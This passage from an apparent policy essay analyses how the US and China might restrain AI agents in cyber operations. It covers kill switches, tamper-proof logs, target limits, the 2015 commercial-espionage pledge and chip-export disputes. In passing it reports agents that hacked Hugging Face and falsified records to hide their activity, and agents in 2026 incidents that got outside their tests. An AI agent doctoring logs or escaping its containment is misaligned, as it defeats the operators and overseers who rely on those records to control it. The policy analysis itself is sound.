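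| Log | A system outside the agent's control records each command | Nobody reads the record until the damage is done | Nothing, because the log stays with the operator |

Some of these ideas are older than AI agents. Experts widely attribute Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, to the United States and Israel. It was programmed to stop spreading after a date in June 2012, and to check that it had reached the right kind of industrial equipment before doing any damage. These limits contained the damage far better than the spread. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, but harmed very little equipment beyond its target.

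Outsiders can sometimes use a stop command too. In May 2017 a British researcher halted WannaCry, ransomware that American officials blamed on North Korea, by registering a web address he found in its code. That helped hospitals, but an intelligence agency would not want its target to be able to stop its AI agent the same way. A rival that stole the control channel might even take over the agent. A stop command therefore needs strong protection against outsiders but must still work quickly for the officer in charge.

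The log must also be kept where the agent can't alter it, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying records. Someone also has to read the log, which is hard when one person runs many agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, or nearly 90 each. These agents weren't hacking anyone, but an officer supervising 90 intrusions would have little time for each.

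Just Security recommends built-in checks for tampering, a way to shut an agent down, and approval of high-risk operations by senior officials after a written risk assessment. It warns against relying on technical safeguards alone, since the most capable agents would be built to defeat such safeguards. For the same reason, an agency should put the limit on targets in a separate program that the agent can't change.

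A rival can't see most of these safeguards, and the operator has good reasons to hide them. Chinese engineers could use the approved list to work out which machines to protect, the expiry date to know how long to wait, and the stop command to switch the agent off. If the operator shared a copy of the log, they would suspect it was incomplete. Good safeguards can therefore prevent an accident without reducing the other side's fear of one. Engineers who find an agent in a missile supplier's network have to plan for the worst, even if it was due to delete itself that night.

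### Whether AI could make operations safer

Human hackers also make dangerous mistakes. In 2017, intruders tampering with the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant accidentally shut the plant down twice, which exposed the operation. An AI agent could examine a network more patiently than a tired operator and work out which services depend on a server before changing anything. It could also sort files inside the victim's network and send back only the few its operators need. With fewer mistakes, a spying operation would be less likely to look like an attack.

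In the earlier example of intrusions that touch nuclear systems, suppose AI reduced the risk per intrusion from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. A state carrying out 2,000 intrusions a year would then have about an 18 percent chance of touching a nuclear system at least once, compared with 86 percent at the old rate. That is still higher than the 5 percent risk from 50 intrusions by human teams. Greater precision lowers the total risk only if the number of operations grows more slowly than the risk of each one falls.

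Defenders can use AI too. A power company that finds an intruder in minutes and restores its systems within the hour gives its government less reason to retaliate. Cybersecurity experts interviewed in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, argue that people can test AI models and largely control the risks with established security measures. Better isolation might have kept the agents in the 2026 incidents inside their tests, so those incidents don't refute the experts' argument. In July, Csernatoni and Pawlak noted that Claude Mythos Preview had struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. Newer models have since broken into AISI's Zero Energy range, but that range had no human defenders.

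Better spying may also calm a crisis. If American agencies could see that Chinese troops near Taiwan had orders to return to base, Washington would have less reason to prepare for an invasion. But if Beijing discovered how much the Americans could see, it might fear that they had also located its nuclear forces.

The greatest risk in a more precise agent is that commanders will trust it too much. In the war games with 580 players, confidence in a cyber weapon made teams more willing to plan attacks on a rival's nuclear forces. A general who would refuse to use an imprecise tool on a satellite link shared by nuclear and conventional forces might approve the operation if an agent was expected to disable only the conventional traffic. Even if the agent did exactly that, the officers who lost the link would have only minutes to decide what its loss meant.

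## Would restraint serve either government?

Safer agents and better monitoring would help only governments that want limits. Washington and Beijing may want rules on AI in cyber operations but distrust each other too much to agree on them, or they may both prefer to operate without them. One test is whether each would accept a limit if it were certain that the other would keep it. If both would, better verification might lead to an agreement, but even perfect verification would not produce one if either government still refused.

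### What each government would give up

Restraint in ordinary espionage would almost certainly serve neither government. Both learn a great deal from spying, the law barely restricts it, and neither has offered to stop. Some Americans value the AI talks partly as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing, said in July 2026 that dialogue showed Washington how China was progressing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her asking whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials who read that would have good reason to disclose little in later talks.

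Restraint is more likely to serve both governments when it covers attacks on nuclear command systems by unsupervised agents. Neither government gains much from letting software start a nuclear crisis, and each would be safer if the other's agents stayed out of these systems. Pre-positioning is harder to judge. Chinese commanders planning for a war over Taiwan might value access to American ports so highly that they would keep it even if the United States gave up all its access to Chinese networks. American planners might value access to Chinese ports just as highly.

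As leader and follower in AI, the United States and China also have different fears. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. If he is right, a limit that slowed those laboratories would weaken American defences even if China complied. China fears that a freeze on capabilities would leave it permanently behind. A limit on conduct avoids both objections, as Bessent suggested when he said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

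### When cheating pays

Even if both governments would welcome a limit, each has to consider whether the other would break it in secret. Suppose they have promised not to break into each other's hospitals. Cheating brings a gain, such as the medical records of a rival's officials. It also carries some chance that the victim will discover the breach and identify the culprit, who then pays a cost in sanctions, exposure or retaliation. In the simplest case, cheating pays when

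gain > chance of detection × cost of being caught.

In a made-up example where cheating gains a government 4 points and getting caught loses it 10, the chance of detection must exceed 40 percent to deter cheating. At 30 percent, the expected loss is 3, so the government still comes out ahead by 1.

This assumes that the cheater keeps its gain when caught, which is reasonable for stolen records because the victim can't take them back. It is less reasonable for pre-positioning, since a victim that finds an intruder will usually shut it out. If discovery wiped out the gain, the chance of detection would have to exceed only 4/14, or about 29 percent.

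Governments that expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose from being caught cheating. Suppose the hospital agreement is worth 1 a year to each side and would last another six years, but collapses if one side catches the other cheating. The loss from being caught then rises from 10 to 16. The risk of accidents reduces the gain. An agent might spread back into the attacker's own country, as NotPetya did in Russia. If the attacker expects to lose 1 on average from such accidents, the gain falls from 4 to 3.

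| Case | Gain | Cost of being caught | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest case | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| A discovered breach also ends an agreement worth 6 | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| Accidents cost the attacker 1 on average | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Both of these apply | 3 | 16 | 19% |
| The victim punishes only half the breaches it discovers | 4 | 5 on average | 80% |
| War is close, and access is worth far more | 12 | 10 | Even certain detection would not deter |

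The risk of accidents can deter a government from cheating even when the cheating would go undetected. An attacker that expected to lose more than 4 from accidents would have no reason to cheat. This is one reason rules on autonomous attacks look more achievable than rules on spying. But a government counts mainly the damage to its own country, and officials who trust their AI agents will think the risk is close to zero.

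The benefit of repeated dealings can also disappear. In the last year of the agreement, neither government has future cooperation left to lose, so the required chance of detection returns to 40 percent. The same happens earlier if one government thinks the other is about to withdraw.

AI agents could make cheating more attractive by reducing the skilled labour it requires. Suppose the records are worth 6 and stealing them takes labour worth 2, for a gain of 4. If an agent did nearly all that work at almost no cost, the gain would approach 6, and the chance of detection needed to deter the theft would rise to almost 60 percent.

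### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

One promise the two governments made about cyber operations allows a rough test of this reasoning. On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), they also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, to hold high-level talks twice a year, and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. The text did not provide for inspectors or penalties.

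eWeek's *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes* pointed out that the promise covered only economic espionage, so both governments could keep spying for national security. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, wrote that China seemed to be accepting the American distinction between the two kinds of spying for the first time. Washington gave up little by making the promise, because it already maintained that its agencies did not steal secrets for companies. Some observers doubted that the Chinese military shared Xi's intentions.

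The wording also made breaches hard to prove, because whether a theft was a breach depended on the thief's purpose. Stolen navigation software could guide a missile or help a company build a competing product, and the victim seldom learns who received it.

Washington could impose penalties outside the agreement. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies for economic gain. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against people and organisations involved in serious cyber attacks or the theft of trade secrets. Shortly before Xi's visit, news outlets reported that American officials were preparing to use this power against Chinese companies and individuals. By mid-October they had not used it against anyone, so Beijing still had sanctions to avoid.

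### Why the intrusions fell

The best-known evidence on what happened next is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covers 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of the break-ins, 182 were in American networks. FireEye recorded more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

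The pledge can't have started this decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought it might have been meant to avoid bad publicity. The company's other explanations fit the dates to different degrees:

| Explanation | How well it fits the dates | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Public exposure of Chinese hackers | Major reports appeared in early 2013, over a year before the decline | Why the effect would have taken so long |
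| American indictments | Prosecutors announced the first in May 2014, just before the decline | Whether charges against officers in China worried their superiors |
| Threat of sanctions | It came in 2015, so it could only have prolonged the decline | Whether Beijing believed the threat |
| Xi's military reforms and anti-corruption campaign | The campaign was under way by 2013, but the main military reorganisation came at the end of 2015 | How much hacking officers had been doing for private profit |

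Kevin Mandia of FireEye said that several causes "all contributed to a positive result", according to NDTV. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much Washington achieved. If Xi was mainly stopping officers from using state hackers for their own purposes, intrusions might have fallen without American pressure.

The figures may also exaggerate the decline. FireEye drew its data from its own investigations and customers, and a sceptic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* called the sample small. One hacking group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them, and some of the new ones were harder to detect. Another apparently stopped attacking American organisations but kept using American servers and broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States,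 Europe and Japan after the pledge.

Even so, a real decline seems likely. In November 2018, according to the South China Morning Post, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, and he had access to other evidence.

### The accusations of 2018

Joyce made that remark while accusing China of breaking the agreement. He said the Chinese were "well beyond the bounds" of it and that their behaviour had worsened over the previous year, Bloomberg reported. But American agencies had been slow to agree publicly that China had breached it. The US Trade Representative made the same accusation that spring, in a report that prepared the way for tariffs, yet in July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's compliance (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

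In December 2018 the Justice Department announced charges against two alleged members of a Chinese hacking group called APT10 and said their activity violated the 2015 commitment. Britain accused China of breaking a similar promise to London, according to SecurityWeek.

The Council on Foreign Relations has raised the possibility that Beijing never meant to stop commercial espionage and only wanted to stop getting caught. Another possibility is that Beijing later had less to lose from being caught. In 2015 it could avoid sanctions and protect a summit by showing restraint. By 2018 Washington was imposing tariffs over a much wider set of complaints, so restraint in cyberspace gained it less. The second explanation is incomplete, because Joyce's account suggests that behaviour began to worsen before most of the tariffs took effect. Public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

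The episode offers limited encouragement for AI. A rule about conduct may have helped sustain restraint for about two years without inspectors, while victims could find some breaches and Washington had a penalty it had not yet used. But the rule prohibited something Washington claimed not to do anyway. A ban on pre-positioning would require both governments to give up access they probably value.

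### Whether one government can make itself believed

Some theorists think rivals like these are stuck. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, gives five conditions under which sensible individual choices produce a bad result for everyone: several actors independently choose whether to cooperate, their choices can harm others, each does better by refusing no matter what the others do, all would be better off if all cooperated, and nobody can reliably enforce cooperation. The paper applies this to working hours, which have stayed long despite rising productivity, and to AI development.

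Dasdan concludes that AI is harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were, partly because its civilian and military uses are difficult to separate, compliance is hard to verify, and economic and military pressures push in the same direction. Dasdan's example is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on regulating weapons.

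These conditions describe an AI race better than a ban on attacking hospitals. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, so each had an urgent reason to use every drone it could get. The United States and China have no such reason in peacetime. Dasdan also argues that repeated dealings sustain cooperation only if players are patient, the game has no end and everyone can perfectly observe everyone else. The last requirement is too strict, because in the hospital example a 25 percent chance of detection was enough to sustain cooperation once the future of the agreement was at stake. The fourth condition, that all would gain from cooperation, probably does not hold for espionage, because both governments seem to prefer the freedom to spy.

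Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more hopeful about what a state can do alone. They consider a future in which the United States has AI so powerful that other countries fear for their survival and might attack first, which would give Washington its own reason to reassure them. They compare this to moments in the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. Their subject is much larger than cyber operations, but a government promising restraint in cyber operations would have the same difficulty being believed.

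Patell and Guest discuss a method called "tying hands", which means increasing the penalty for breaking a promise. An American president could publicly vow that no agency would let an AI agent attack a Chinese waterworks without a human order. If investigators exposed such an attack, the president would lose credibility at home and abroad. In the formula above, the vow increases the penalty for being caught. Patell and Guest doubt that the increase would be large, because American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited.

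They also argue that a promise worth keeping today may not be worth keeping once AI has made the United States far stronger, and that a government's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because the same people find power tempting. American cyber policy has already changed with a new president, when Trump replaced Obama's approval rules in 2018. China has had the same leader since 2012, but outsiders can see even less of how his government makes decisions.

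Patell and Guest's other method, a "foreclosure guarantee", is an action that makes the feared conduct difficult or impossible. In cyber operations, a government could do this on a small scale by giving up a zero-day. Suppose the NSA knows of a flaw in a pump controller that both countries use and reports it to the manufacturer. Chinese engineers can install the patch and check that it fixes a real flaw. No later president can use that flaw against the patched pumps, and American waterworks become safer too. But the NSA might know of ten other flaws, and an aggressive government could sacrifice one to appear harmless.

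Neither method would convince Beijing that the United States had given up offensive operations, but that may not be necessary. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance is easier when a rival is unsure how capable or hostile the other side is, because the rival may need only slightly more confidence to decide against an extreme step. Disclosing a few flaws and setting a clear public rule could make Chinese officials a little less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, with little loss to American agencies. These steps would do much less to persuade China to abandon its own access to American networks, which has military value whether or not Beijing trusts Washington.

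### How chip controls affect the bargain

The dispute over AI chips makes it harder for either side to offer such reassurance. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for smuggling.

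The rule could hurt Chinese developers. Before it appeared, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). But the rule would do little to stop hackers from running an existing model, which takes far less computing power than the threshold.

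China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. To Beijing, the rule looked like a breach of that bargain. American officials, meanwhile, complained that Chinese shipments of rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller amounts than they expected. If each government already thinks the other has broken an informal deal about visible goods, it will be less willing to trust a promise about secret operations.

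The same American officials are involved in both disputes. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the chip rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, and Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI talks with China. This could help him negotiate, because he can influence access to chips that Beijing wants. But it also gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that any limit he proposes is another way to hold China back.

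The dispute did not stop diplomacy. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Xi had an incentive to protect his relationship with Trump to prevent further controls. But general promises require little of either leader. China would lose military access under a ban on pre-positioning, and Beijing could reasonably ask for something valuable in return, such as chips. Washington would hesitate to sell chips that could help China build better models in exchange for a promise it could hardly check.

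Chip controls could still work as a penalty, but only if they depended on China's conduct in cyberspace. In 2015 Beijing could hope to avoid sanctions by changing its behaviour. The published accounts of the 2026 talks mention no similar offer on chips, and a restriction that stays whatever China does gives it no reason to stop hacking. Licences that Washington could suspend after a breach would come closer to the 2015 threat. Such licences may have become possible in January 2026, when the American Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began considering some exports of chips such as the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. But Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, so losing those licences might not worry Beijing much.
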